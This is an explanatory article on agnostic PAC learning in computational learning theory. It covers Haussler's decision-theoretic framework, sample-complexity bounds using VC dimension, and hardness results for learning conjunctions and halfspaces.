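# Agnostic PAC learning: learning without assuming that the truth lies in the hypothesis class

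## What does it mean to learn when no available hypothesis is true?

Agnostic PAC learning is a mathematical model of learning from examples. It belongs to computational learning theory, the part of computer science concerned with what algorithms can learn and how much data and time they need. The learner is an algorithm that receives labelled examples and outputs a rule for labelling new ones. Whoever sets up the problem fixes a collection of rules in advance, called the hypothesis class H, and the learner has to do nearly as well as the best rule in H. The best rule may be poor, and the process that generates the data need not resemble any rule in H. David Haussler set out the statistical framework in 1992. Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie named the model and began the study of its computational cost. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from an older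 model that makes a much stronger assumption about where the labels come from.

### The PAC model and its assumption

Leslie Valiant introduced the older model in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). He asked which concepts a machine could learn from examples in a feasible number of steps, meaning a number that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The learner receives positive examples of the concept, which may occur with any frequencies, and can also query an oracle. One parameter bounds both the error and the chance of failure.

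The version now in general use is simpler, and Servedio (2025) sets it out in full in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. An unknown probability distribution generates instances, and an unknown target function f labels each instance 0 or 1. The learner sees m independent instances with their labels and outputs a hypothesis h. The error of h is the probability that h and f disagree on a fresh instance from the same distribution. An algorithm PAC-learns H if, for every distribution, every target f in H and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis with error at most ε. The number m may depend on ε and δ, but not on the distribution or the target. The definition allows an error of ε because a finite sample can miss rare instances, and it allows failure with probability δ because a whole sample is occasionally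 unrepresentative.

Agnostic learning gives up the assumption expressed by the words "every target f in H". Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, call this assumption realizability, meaning that some hypothesis in H makes no errors on the data source. Servedio gives two reasons for assuming something like this. Labels must contain some regularity, since nobody can predict a label that comes from a fresh coin toss. A learner with limited computing time also cannot handle arbitrarily complex targets, and restricting f to a class of simple functions limits the target's complexity.

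Under realizability, a learner can work by elimination. The true rule never errs, so the learner can discard any rule that makes a mistake on a training example and return any rule that remains. With enough examples, the remaining rules probably all have low error.

Suppose now that the hypothesis class H does not contain the true rule. Let the instances be doses of a drug, spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and let the drug work exactly when the dose lies between 0.3 and 0.8. Let H contain only threshold rules, each of which predicts that the drug works at every dose from some value t upwards. Once the sample includes one dose between 0.3 and 0.8 and another above 0.8, no rule in H fits it, because any rule that labels the first dose positive also labels the second positive. With 20 examples, the chance that some threshold fits is about 1.2 percent, so a learner that looks for a consistent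 rule will almost certainly return nothing. More data makes this outcome even more likely.

Yet some thresholds are better than others. The rule t = 0.3 errs only on doses above 0.8, so it is wrong 20 percent of the time. The rule t = 0 is wrong half the time, and t = 0.8 is wrong 70 percent of the time. A sensible learner would settle near 0.3, for instance by choosing the threshold with the fewest mistakes on the sample, which is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). This doesn't count as success under the PAC definition, because no threshold gets the error below 0.2.

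### Haussler's framework

Haussler started from complaints that people in applied machine learning had repeatedly made about the PAC model. The model covered only yes-or-no labels, and many learning problems have no labels. Some practitioners doubted that any target function lay behind their data, and they were not satisfied with the existing noise models. In response, Haussler rebuilt the model on statistical decision theory, drawing on work by Vladimir Vapnik, Alexey Chervonenkis and David Pollard.

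The framework has six components. The learner sees an instance x from a set X, takes an action a from a set A, and then observes an outcome y from a set Y. It chooses its actions using a decision rule, which assigns an action to every instance and is selected from a set H. A family of joint distributions over pairs (x, y) represents the possible states of nature, and Haussler usually let this family include every such distribution. The last component is a loss function l(y, a), which measures how bad action a is when the outcome is y, on a scale from 0 to some fixed maximum.

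A joint distribution determines how often each x occurs and how likely each y is given x. The same x can therefore have different outcomes on different occasions, so there is no longer a target function. A rule h is judged by its risk, which is its expected loss on a fresh pair (x, y). Haussler kept one simplifying assumption, that the learner's action does not affect the outcome. In his first example, x is a horse race, the action a is a bet that does not affect the race, y is the order of finish, and the loss is the money lost.

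Several familiar problems are special cases. In classification, the actions are guesses at the outcome, as when a doctor reads test results and names a disease, and the loss can be larger for more harmful misdiagnoses. The PAC model is the special case of classification in which y is a fixed function of x and every mistake has a loss of 1, so the risk is the probability of a mistake. In regression, the outcome is usually a number. The best action for a given x is the mean of its outcomes under the squared loss (a − y)² and their median under the absolute loss |a − y|, so the choice of loss determines what the learner is trying to estimate. A doctor might also state probabilities, say 55 percent for one disease, 5 percent for another and 40 percent for neither. The loss is then −log of the probability given to the actual outcome.

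Density estimation fits this framework when the examples are instances without outcomes. Each rule in H is a candidate probability density, and its loss on x is −log of the density it assigns to x. The rule with the lowest risk is then the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true density, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. "Best in the class" therefore has a definite meaning even when H does not contain the true density.

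Haussler defined a new goal in terms of opt, the lowest risk that any rule in H attains. The learner succeeds if, whichever distribution in the family generates the data, it has probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a rule with risk at most opt + ε. When opt is zero, this is the same as the old PAC criterion. Haussler also used a relative distance between two risks r and s, |r − s| / (ν + r + s) for a chosen ν > 0, because it gives better bounds on the number of examples in some important cases.

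Agnostic PAC learning compares the learner with the best rule in H because no learner is guaranteed to come near the best rule of all on every data source. For yes-or-no labels, the best rule of all picks the likelier label for each instance, and statisticians call it the Bayes optimal rule. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a precise form of this limit, called the "no free lunch" theorem. For any binary classification algorithm and any sample size smaller than half the number of possible instances, there is a data source on which some function makes no errors, but the algorithm has at least a 1 in 7 chance of ending with an error of 1/8 or more. The proof relies on the instances missing from the sample. Each of them could carry either label without changing the sample, so for some labelling the algorithm's guesses are bad. A guarantee that holds for every data source therefore has to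 be relative to a benchmark, and agnostic learning takes that benchmark from H.

Haussler named three practical issues that this view of learning raises. The first, and the only one he treated, is how many random examples the learner needs to avoid overfitting, which means choosing a rule that does well on the training data and badly on new data. The second is whether H contains a rule close to the Bayes optimal rule. If it doesn't, no method that stays inside H will come close either, and picking a good H often takes considerable insight into the subject. The third is the computation needed to get from the examples to a rule.

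### The word "agnostic" and the touchstone class

In *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (1994), Kearns, Schapire and Sellie adopted Haussler's framework almost unchanged and turned to the third issue. They chose the word "agnostic", whose root means "not known", to stress that the designer of a learning algorithm may have no prior knowledge about the target function. In the abstract they go further and say that the designer gives up the belief that nature has a simple or succinct explanation. As far as they could recall, the term came from a conversation among Sally Goldman, Ron Rivest, Kearns and Schapire.

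Their one structural addition was the touchstone class. Haussler's H did two jobs, since it held the rules that the learner could output and also set the standard for judging the output. Kearns and colleagues separated the two. The touchstone class supplies the standard, and the learner may choose its output from a different and usually larger class. The formal requirement then reads as follows. For every distribution that the assumptions allow, and for every ε and δ, the learner draws a number of examples polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ and outputs a hypothesis h such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

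risk(h) ≤ opt + ε,

where opt is the lowest risk in the touchstone class. If the running time is polynomial as well, the learning counts as efficient.

In the drug example with ε = 0.05, a learner confined to thresholds succeeds if it outputs any t between 0.25 and 0.35. A learner free to output intervals must also achieve a risk of at most 0.25, and it may do much better, though the definition doesn't require this. The extra freedom matters mostly for computation. Theorists already knew that some classes in the ordinary PAC model can be learned efficiently once the learner may express its answer in a richer form than the target's, and Kearns and colleagues wanted to allow the same in the agnostic model. They had reason to, since they also showed that a learner restricted to the touchstone class can face an intractable problem even when the rules in the class are very simple.

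*Understanding Machine Learning* uses H for the class against which the learner is judged, which earlier work called the touchstone class. A learner is proper if it must output a member of H and improper if it may output something else. The book notes that "improper" is not a criticism.

The meaning of "agnostic PAC model" has also changed. Kearns and colleagues used the name for the case in which a fixed function, which can be any Boolean function, labels every instance. The drug example fits this case. Later authors generally allow any joint distribution over instances and labels, as *Fast Agnostic Learners in the Plane* (2025) does, so identical instances can have different labels. In the textbook's example, two papayas have the same colour and softness, but only one tastes good.

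*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) treats learning with arbitrary but fixed labels as a separate setting, between realizable and fully agnostic learning. When each instance always has the same label, a learner can memorise the labels it has seen and reuse them, which reduces the number of examples it needs for some classes.

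The broader usage also doesn't distinguish random label noise from misspecification, the failure of H to contain the truth. *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (2026) describes opt as a measure of how noisy the problem is. Measured against thresholds, the drug example has a noise level of 20 percent, all of it from misspecification, because nothing random happens to its labels.

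Agnostic learning relaxes the assumptions about labels, but not those about sampling. Kearns and colleagues state that they do not try to remove the assumption that examples are independent. The test examples must also come from the same source as the training examples. The agnostic guarantee therefore does not cover Servedio's example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

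### Three sources of error

We can separate the sources of error by changing the drug example. Suppose patients differ in ways the dose does not record, so that in a random 10 percent of cases the result is the opposite of what the dose suggests. The Bayes optimal rule still predicts positive for doses between 0.3 and 0.8, but it is now wrong 10 percent of the time. The best threshold is still t = 0.3, with a risk of 0.26. Suppose the learner, using a limited sample, outputs t = 0.35, which has a risk of 0.30.

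That 0.30 has three parts. The first 0.10 is unavoidable error, which no rule based on the dose alone can escape. The next 0.16 is the gap between the Bayes optimal rule and the best threshold, and it comes from the limits of H. The last 0.04 is the learner's excess risk, the result of having seen only so much data. In general,

risk(h) = Bayes risk + (opt − Bayes risk) + (risk(h) − opt).

*Understanding Machine Learning* combines the first two parts into the approximation error, which always includes the Bayes risk, and calls the third the estimation error. How much error is unavoidable also depends on what the instances record. If x included the patient's weight as well as the dose, some failures that seem random might become predictable.

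The agnostic guarantee controls only the third part. More data can push the 0.04 towards zero but cannot reduce the 0.26. In the extreme case where each label is a fair coin toss, every rule has a risk of one half, so opt is one half and even a learner that ignores its data meets the requirement.

Reducing the middle part requires a different H. If the class contained all intervals, opt in the drug example would fall from 0.26 to 0.10 and the misspecification would be gone. But the third part would be harder to reduce, because a learner with more rules to choose from has more chances to pick one that fits the sample by luck, and it generally needs more examples to reach the same ε.

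## How many examples does it take to come close to the best hypothesis?

A learner observes losses only on its training examples, so its excess risk depends on how well training loss predicts risk. For one rule fixed in advance, training loss gets close to risk with enough examples, because it is an average of independent losses whose expected value is the risk. But the learner picks its rule after seeing the data, and the rule with the lowest training loss may have done well partly by luck. The usual remedy is uniform convergence, which means that training loss is close to risk for every rule in H at once.

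Suppose the two differ by at most ε/2 for every rule in H. Let ĥ be the rule that ERM picks and h* a rule whose risk is opt, and write train(h) for the training loss of h. Then

risk(ĥ) ≤ train(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ train(h*) + ε/2 ≤ risk(h*) + ε = opt + ε.

The middle inequality holds because no rule in H has a lower training loss than ĥ, and the other two follow from uniform convergence. The argument does not depend on how the labels are generated. Kearns and colleagues show that a learner whose output class differs from the touchstone class needs uniform convergence only for the output class and for a single near-best touchstone rule.

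### Finite classes

When H is finite and each loss is 0 or 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of examples. For one rule, the probability that training loss and risk differ by more than ε/2 is at most 2exp(−mε²/2). The probability that this happens to any rule in H is at most |H| times as large. Setting that product to at most δ gives

m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ).

Under realizability, the learner can discard every hypothesis that misclassifies an example. A hypothesis with error above ε survives m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ exp(−εm). By a union bound over the finite class H, m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ) examples are enough to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every surviving hypothesis has error at most ε.

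Suppose the drug example allows thresholds at only 1,000 chosen doses, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The agnostic formula gives 9,765 examples and the realizable one gives 231. A class of a million rules would raise the agnostic figure only to about 15,300, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the size of H. Changing ε has a much larger effect. With 1,000 rules, halving ε to 0.025 quadruples the agnostic figure to 39,060 but only doubles the realizable one, to 461.

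### Why the agnostic cost grows with 1/ε²

A class of just two rules shows that the square in 1/ε² is unavoidable. One rule always answers yes and the other always answers no. Each label is a coin toss that lands yes with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, and the learner doesn't know which. The better rule has risk 1/2 − ε and the worse one 1/2 + ε, so a learner confined to these rules has to find the better one.

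In m tosses, the two coins' expected numbers of yeses differ by 2εm, while the actual count typically deviates from its expected value by about √m/2. Telling the coins apart reliably requires εm to be at least comparable to √m/2, so m must be at least on the order of 1/ε². With ε = 0.05 and 100 tosses, the expected counts are 55 and 45 and the typical deviation is 5, so going with the majority picks the wrong rule about 16 percent of the time. Reducing that error rate to 1 percent takes about 540 tosses.

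Under realizability, one mistake is enough to rule out a hypothesis, and a hypothesis with error ε makes a mistake about once every 1/ε examples. In the agnostic case, every hypothesis may make mistakes, so the learner has to compare error rates, and detecting a small difference between them takes many examples.

The 1/ε² growth also depends on requiring a risk of at most opt + ε rather than some multiple of opt. One setting of the parameters in Haussler's relative distance between risks requires only risk(h) ≤ 3·opt + ε, and the number of examples then grows roughly as 1/ε. When opt is tiny, the smaller sample is worth the weaker guarantee. In the drug example, where opt is 0.2, the guarantee would permit a risk above 0.6, which is worse than guessing.

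### Infinite classes

The formula with |H| doesn't help when H contains a threshold at every dose between 0 and 1, because H is then infinite. But these thresholds can label m distinct doses in only m + 1 ways, because the labelling depends only on how many of the doses lie below the threshold t. The VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, generalises this observation. It is the size of the largest set of points that H can label in every possible way. Thresholds have d = 1, since no threshold labels the lower of two doses positive and the higher one negative. Intervals have d = 2. Halfspaces in n dimensions, which label points according to which side of a flat boundary they fall on, have d = n + 1.

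By a result usually called Sauer's lemma, the class produces at most (em/d)^d labellings of m points when m ≥ d, where e is the base of natural logarithms. With d = 10 and m = 1,000, this bound is about 10²⁴, compared with roughly 10³⁰¹ possible labellings.

To use the count, the standard proof adds an imaginary second sample of m examples. If some rule's training loss is far from its risk, its losses on the two samples probably differ too, and that difference depends only on how the rule labels the 2m points. For any one labelling, swapping examples at random between the two samples is unlikely to produce a large difference. Adding these small probabilities over all the labellings gives a sample size of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε². Chaining, a finer technique that approximates each rule in successively smaller steps, removes the factor log(1/ε).

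The resulting rates are the best possible up to constants. Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, gives them as

(d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case and (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case.

ERM attains the agnostic rate. A finite d is also necessary for a learner's worst-case excess risk to tend to zero. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, trace this result to Vapnik and Chervonenkis.

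Uniform convergence is sufficient for learning, but in more general settings it is not necessary. Zou studies rules that may be undefined at some instances, such as a halfspace that is undefined near its boundary, and counts an undefined answer as a mistake. ERM can fail for classes of such rules even when d is finite, but Zou constructs a different learner that achieves the ordinary agnostic rate.

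For rules with numerical outputs, Haussler used Pollard's pseudo dimension. A class shatters k points, each assigned a level, if for every way of labeling the points "above" or "below", some rule's output exceeds the level at exactly the points labeled "above". The pseudo dimension is the largest k for which the class shatters some k points with suitable levels. For yes-or-no rules, it equals the VC dimension. If losses lie between 0 and M, a sample of order (M²/ε²)(d log(M/ε) + log(1/δ)) is enough for uniform convergence, where d is now the pseudo dimension of the class of losses that the rules produce.

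Haussler applied the theory to neural networks. For a network of N threshold units with W adjustable weights and biases in total, the number of examples that suffices is of order

(W log(N/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε².

This agreed with the rule of thumb that the training set should grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Haussler thought the bounds were too crude for choosing a sample size in practice, and expected that holding back some examples as a test would work better. For large modern networks, the bounds can be too loose to guarantee anything. Ben-David and colleagues point to experiments in which deep networks fit their training data almost perfectly even when the labels are random. With random labels, the network's training loss is near zero but every rule has a risk of one half, so uniform convergence fails at that sample size, and a guarantee for such a network has to come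 from some other argument.

### Joining the two rates

When the best rule in a class errs on one example in a hundred, the class is not realizable, but the full agnostic sample size seems larger than necessary. When an event has a small probability p, its frequency in m trials typically differs from p by about √(p/m). Near-best rules err at a rate close to opt, so their training losses should differ from their true losses by about √(opt/m), which is much less than 1/√m when opt is small.

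This turns out to be the right correction. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, derive from earlier work by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi that every learner faces some class and data source on which, with probability at least δ, its excess risk is at least a constant times

√(opt(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m.

When opt = 0, only the realizable rate remains, and when opt is a sizeable constant, the square-root term dominates and gives the agnostic rate. The known bound for ERM has extra logarithmic factors in both terms. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) found a learner that matches the square-root term and exceeds the other term by a factor of log⁵(m/d). In August 2026, Mathiasen and colleagues removed that factor with a learner that does not need opt or δ as input.

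Leaving out constants and δ, learning takes about d·opt/ε² + d/ε examples, where opt is the best rule's error and ε is the permitted excess error. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 21,000 examples at opt = 0.2, 2,000 at opt = 0.01 and 1,000 at opt = 0. Most of the extra examples required in the agnostic setting are no longer needed once opt is as small as ε.

Their proof begins with a fixed set of n labelled points. A learner predicts each point's label in turn, with only that label hidden, and we count its mistakes. The possible labellings of the n points form the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two that differ in a single label. Hiding a label leaves two candidates, which are the two ends of an edge, and predicting the label means drawing an arrow along that edge towards one of them. The number of mistakes is the number of arrows that leave the corner of the true labelling.

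The task is to direct all the edges so that few arrows leave any corner. Mathiasen and colleagues show that if the best rule in H makes k mistakes on a labelling, at most k + 120√(dk) + 7,202d arrows need to leave its corner. They pick a random subset of the points, fit the best rule in H to it, and measure how often that rule mislabels a given point outside the subset. The two ends of an edge differ only at that point, so both yield the same fitted rule, and the rule is wrong for exactly one of them. The two error frequencies therefore add up to 1, which splits the edge fractionally between its ends. Hall's theorem, a combinatorial result, converts these fractions into a single direction for each edge. An earlier construction by Philip Long had a coefficient of 15 on k, which would have led to a guarantee relative to 15·opt.

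Performing well on average over hidden labels does not guarantee a small probability of failure. The learner therefore trains on longer and longer initial segments of its sample and averages the predictions. It sets aside about a third of its data to choose the cut-off that turns this average into a yes or a no.

This learner is generally improper, since its combined predictions need not match any single member of H. The proved constant is also large, 7·10⁸ in the main statement. With d = 10 and opt = 0.2, the bound falls below 1, the risk of a rule that is always wrong, only when m exceeds 10¹⁸. The theorem therefore settles how the excess risk scales with d, opt, m and δ, but it doesn't help in deciding how much data to collect.

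### Does misspecification cost as much as noise?

The coin argument relied on random labels. The labels in the original drug example are fixed, so a learner can memorise them, which might reduce the number of examples it needs.

Whether memorising helps depends on the class's diameter K, the largest number of points on which two of its members disagree. Thresholds on a continuous scale have infinite diameter. Ben-David and Urner (2014) proved that every class of infinite diameter still needs at least on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² examples, and that for every VC dimension d some class needs the full agnostic number. This is because an adversary can spread the probability over so many points that the sample almost never contains the same one twice. When no point repeats, the learner can't distinguish labels fixed in advance by tossing a biased coin for each point from labels decided by a new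 toss for each example.

The result changes when H has a finite diameter K, meaning that any two of its rules differ on at most K points. The learner can pick any rule h₀ in H, repeat the labels it has seen, and use h₀ everywhere else. The best rule differs from h₀ on at most K points. After roughly K/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor, the unseen points among those K have a total probability of at most ε, so the excess risk is at most ε. Ben-David and Urner obtained an upper bound of this size, but their only lower bound was the one for the realizable case.

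Ben-David and colleagues have since replaced K by K^(1/3)·d^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors and with δ held fixed. They also constructed classes that need this many examples. Their learner combines memorising with ERM. The older bound was often worse than the ordinary agnostic bound, which ignores the fact that the labels are fixed. For two rules that disagree on 1,000 points, with ε = 0.01 and constants and logarithms left out, the old bound gives 100,000 examples, the ordinary agnostic bound 10,000 and the new one 1,000.

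A rough calculation explains the cube root. Suppose the learner must compare "all yes" and "all no" on K points with a small total probability p, where each point's label was fixed in advance by flipping a coin that lands "yes" with probability 1/2 + γ or 1/2 − γ. Choosing the wrong rule adds about pγ to the error, so the hard case has pγ close to ε. The sample contains about mp of these points, and finding the direction of the bias takes about 1/γ² of them, so the learner can't reliably tell which rule is better until m reaches about p/ε². A larger p raises this threshold, but it also lets the learner memorise more labels. Knowing the labels of mp points out of K reduces its error by about mp²/K. With m at the threshold, this reduction cancels the error added by a wrong choice when p ≈ K^(1/3)ε, which gives a sample size of about K^(1/3)/ε.

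So misspecification alone can raise the number of examples needed as much as noise does, at least when the members of H disagree on very many points. For infinite diameter, the exact number needed is still an open question, because the known upper and lower bounds on the 1/ε² term use two different measures of the class, and nobody has shown whether these measures can differ.

### Classes too rich for any fixed sample

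These sample sizes must be large enough for every data source. On one fixed source, learning can be much faster. If the class is finite, the gap in risk between the best rules and the rest is fixed, so the chance of choosing wrongly falls exponentially with m. Hanneke and Moran show that infinite classes fall into three groups: those where the excess risk can fall almost exponentially, those where it can fall faster than 1/√m, and those with no guaranteed rate. Even in the last group, some learner's excess risk tends to zero on every source, but the number of examples needed depends on the source, which the learner does not know.

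Kearns and colleagues use step functions on the interval from 0 to 1 to show the trouble this causes. With at most s steps, the pseudo dimension is at most 2s − 1, and agnostic learning is possible. They then remove the limit on s. The instances are drawn uniformly from the interval, the labels are 0 or 1, and the loss is the squared error.

Consider two data sources. In the first, every label is a fair coin toss, and the best step function is the constant 1/2, which has one step and a risk of 1/4. In the second, the interval is divided into t equal steps, and one coin toss per step fixes the label of every point on it in advance. The best step function for this source has t steps and a risk of zero. The two sources look identical until two examples land on the same step, which takes about √t examples. If a learner stops sooner, the next instance will probably fall on a step with no earlier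 examples, so the learner's expected loss on the second source is close to 1/4 at best. Since t can be arbitrarily large, no fixed sample size is enough.

Letting the sample grow with the number of steps required does not solve the learner's problem. To do well on the second source, it must wait for at least about √t examples. But if the labels were in fact coin tosses, a single step would have been enough, and nearly all of that data was unnecessary.

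## Can a computer find a near-best hypothesis in reasonable time?

ERM needs a manageable number of examples, but its definition includes no method for finding the rule with the lowest training loss. This is easy for thresholds, because a program can sort the doses in the sample and try all m + 1 cut-offs. It is much harder when instances consist of n yes-or-no variables and H is the class of conjunctions. A conjunction can require each variable to be 1, require it to be 0 or ignore it, and it labels an instance positive exactly when all its requirements are met. With three options for each variable, there are 3ⁿ conjunctions. For n = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula for finite classes gives about 92,000 examples, but there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ conjunctions, too many for any computer to try.

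Under realizability, the learner can take a shortcut by starting with all 2n possible requirements and deleting each one that some positive example violates. The true conjunction's requirements all survive, so the result fits every training example. In the agnostic setting, a few positive examples that the best conjunction gets wrong can delete the requirements that make it good. Kearns and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time learner that must output a conjunction can guarantee a risk of at most opt + ε unless RP = NP, which few theorists expect. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and RP contains the problems that a randomised algorithm can solve quickly with a small, one-sided chance of error.

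### The set-cover reduction

The proof shows that such a learner could solve set cover, which is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Given a list of objects and a list of sets of those objects, the task is to pick the fewest sets that together contain every object. For example, if the objects are 1, 2 and 3 and the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, any two sets are enough, but one is not. Kearns and colleagues give each set a variable, here x₁, x₂ and x₃, and construct a data source from the problem. The data source for this example has seven points.

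| Point (x₁x₂x₃) | Stands for | True label | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 010 | object 1 | negative | 7/48 |
| 001 | object 2 | negative | 7/48 |
| 100 | object 3 | negative | 7/48 |
| 011 | set {1, 2} | positive | 1/48 |
| 101 | set {2, 3} | positive | 1/48 |
| 110 | set {1, 3} | positive | 1/48 |
| 111 | nothing | positive | 24/48 |

An object's point has a 0 in the position of every set that contains the object. The true rule labels a point positive when at least two of its variables are 1.

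A conjunction that requires some variable to be 0 gets the point 111 wrong, so its risk is at least 24/48. Each remaining conjunction corresponds to a collection of sets. Requiring x₁ = 1 makes the labels of 010 and 001 correct, just as choosing {1, 2} covers objects 1 and 2, but it also mislabels 011, which adds 1/48 to the risk. Each uncovered object adds 7/48. The conjunction "x₁ and x₂" covers everything and has a risk of 2/48, while "x₁ and x₂ and x₃" has a risk of 3/48. With ε = 1/96, half the difference between these two risks, the learner has to output a conjunction with two variables, which give a smallest cover.

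This instance is small enough to solve by eye, but the same construction works for any t objects and n sets, with ε = 1/(8n(t + 1)). Since 1/ε grows only polynomially in n and t, an efficient learner would solve every set-cover problem efficiently.

The theorem holds even if the learner knows the true rule. Whoever runs the reduction also knows all the probabilities, and giving them to the learner would not make the task any easier. The learner would then know everything about the data source, so the difficulty lies in optimization. Kearns and colleagues remark that a perfect, short description of a process may not help in finding an even shorter rule of thumb for it. The theorem applies only to proper learners, because a learner allowed to output other kinds of rule could return the true rule, which has no error.

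### Malicious errors and DNF formulas

Kearns and colleagues also connected agnostic learning to the older problem of learning with malicious errors, where an adversary may replace a small fraction of the training examples with anything it likes. They showed that if a class of moderate VC dimension has an efficient proper agnostic learner, it also has an efficient learner that tolerates malicious errors at a rate proportional to ε. Theorists at the time could achieve that rate only for very limited classes, so Kearns and colleagues took the result as evidence against efficient agnostic learning.

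A proper agnostic learner can be used to solve ERM, the problem of finding a hypothesis in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on a given sample. For a sample of m examples, we run the learner on data drawn uniformly from that sample, with ε below 1/m. Each extra mistake would raise the risk by 1/m, so the learner has to output a hypothesis with the fewest possible mistakes on the sample. A proper learner therefore cannot avoid this optimization problem by using a method other than ERM.

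Their third hardness result also covers improper learners, whose output need not be a conjunction. It shows that agnostic learning of conjunctions is at least as hard as ordinary PAC learning of DNF formulas, which join several conjunctions, called terms, with "or". Suppose that a DNF formula with s terms labels the data and that half the instances are positive. Some term covers at least 1/s of the positive instances and no negative ones, so this term alone is correct with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(2s). An agnostic learner for conjunctions must therefore do slightly better than guessing, and a technique called boosting can combine many such weak rules into an accurate one.

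### Halfspaces

A halfspace labels an instance positive when a weighted sum of its variables reaches some threshold. Every conjunction is a halfspace. For example, "x₁ and x₂" holds exactly when x₁ + x₂ is at least 2. When opt = 0, each training example gives a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy, and linear programming finds suitable weights efficiently. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2016) reports that the best efficient algorithms still do better than guessing when opt is at most about (log n)/n, where n is the number of variables.

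Theorists have long known that finding the halfspace that labels the most sample points correctly is NP-hard. Amaldi and Kann showed that even getting within a factor of 261/262 of the maximum is NP-hard, and others lowered the factor to 415/418 and then 84/85. In 2006, Guruswami and Raghavendra lowered it to 1/2 + ε for any fixed ε above 0, as did a second team, Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami. The factor can't go below 1/2, because either "always yes" or "always no" is right on at least half the sample.

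Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2009) proved in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* that even when some conjunction fits a fraction 1 − ε of the examples, finding a halfspace that is right on a fraction 1/2 + ε of them is NP-hard. Searching the larger class of halfspaces therefore does not make it easy to match the best conjunction. The result applies to widely used methods that output halfspaces, such as the perceptron and support vector machines.

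The proof constructs positive and negative examples whose averages, correlations and other statistics up to the fourth order match. A halfspace that spreads its weight thinly over many variables depends almost entirely on these statistics, so it cannot separate the two groups. A halfspace that relies on a few heavily weighted variables may separate them, but those variables can then be used to find a partial solution to Label Cover, another NP-hard problem.

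### Learners that may output any rule

These NP-hardness proofs don't extend to an improper learner, which may output any rule, including one outside H. As Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz explain in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2014), a typical proof shows that it is hard to tell whether any rule in H fits a given sample. An improper learner may find a rule that fits the sample even when no rule in H does, so its success doesn't show whether H contains such a rule.

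Another way to show that learning is hard is to compare structured samples with random ones. A program can train the learner on part of a sample and test the resulting hypothesis on the rest. No hypothesis predicts coin-toss labels better than chance, so if this one does, the sample has structure. An efficient learner would therefore let the program distinguish structured samples from random ones efficiently, so if that task is hard, learning is hard too.

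Daniely applied this method to halfspaces using the random K-XOR problem. Each constraint names K of n unknown bits and specifies whether their sum must be odd or even. In a long random list of constraints, every assignment of the bits satisfies about half. The task is to distinguish such a list from one in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the constraints. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, Gaussian elimination finds one. But even a small fraction of violated constraints seems to make the problem hard unless the list is very long.

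Daniely proved that, if this problem is hard, no polynomial-time learner for halfspaces can guarantee an error of 1/2 − 1/n^c, for any c above 0, even when opt is below an arbitrarily small constant. If the best halfspace errs on one example in a thousand, an efficient learner may still do no better than guessing. It follows that no efficient learner can guarantee an error within a constant multiple of opt. Using the same approach, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz showed that DNF formulas are hard to learn if a related problem, random K-SAT, is hard. The DNF argument of Kearns and colleagues then implies that agnostic learning of conjunctions is hard for improper learners too.

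Assumptions that random problems are hard can turn out to be false. Daniely and colleagues originally used a much broader one, which Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer refuted about a year later. Tiegel's *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (2023) reached the same conclusion about halfspaces from a more established assumption, that no efficient algorithm can approximate the length of the shortest nonzero vector in every lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). This assumption requires only that some lattices be hard, while Daniely's requires typical random instances to be hard.

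In Tiegel's construction, the positive examples lie in thin, evenly spaced layers perpendicular to a secret direction, and the negative examples lie in layers halfway between them. Both groups look like draws from the same bell-shaped Gaussian distribution unless the direction is known, in which case a polynomial that changes sign between neighbouring layers separates them almost perfectly. A polynomial is a weighted sum of products of the variables, so treating each product as its own variable turns the polynomial rule into a nearly perfect halfspace in a higher dimension. But any efficient learner that did noticeably better than guessing would detect the layers and so solve the lattice problem.

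### Gaussian inputs and Learning With Errors

Tiegel's hardness result uses a contrived distribution of instances, so halfspaces may be easier to learn on real data. A common test case assumes that the instances have a standard Gaussian distribution, while the labels remain arbitrary. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren showed in 2023 that even in this case, if the Learning With Errors problem is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves error opt + 1/(log n)^(1/2+c) in n dimensions, for any c above 0. Their proof needed halfspaces whose boundary misses the origin. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extended the result to halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin.

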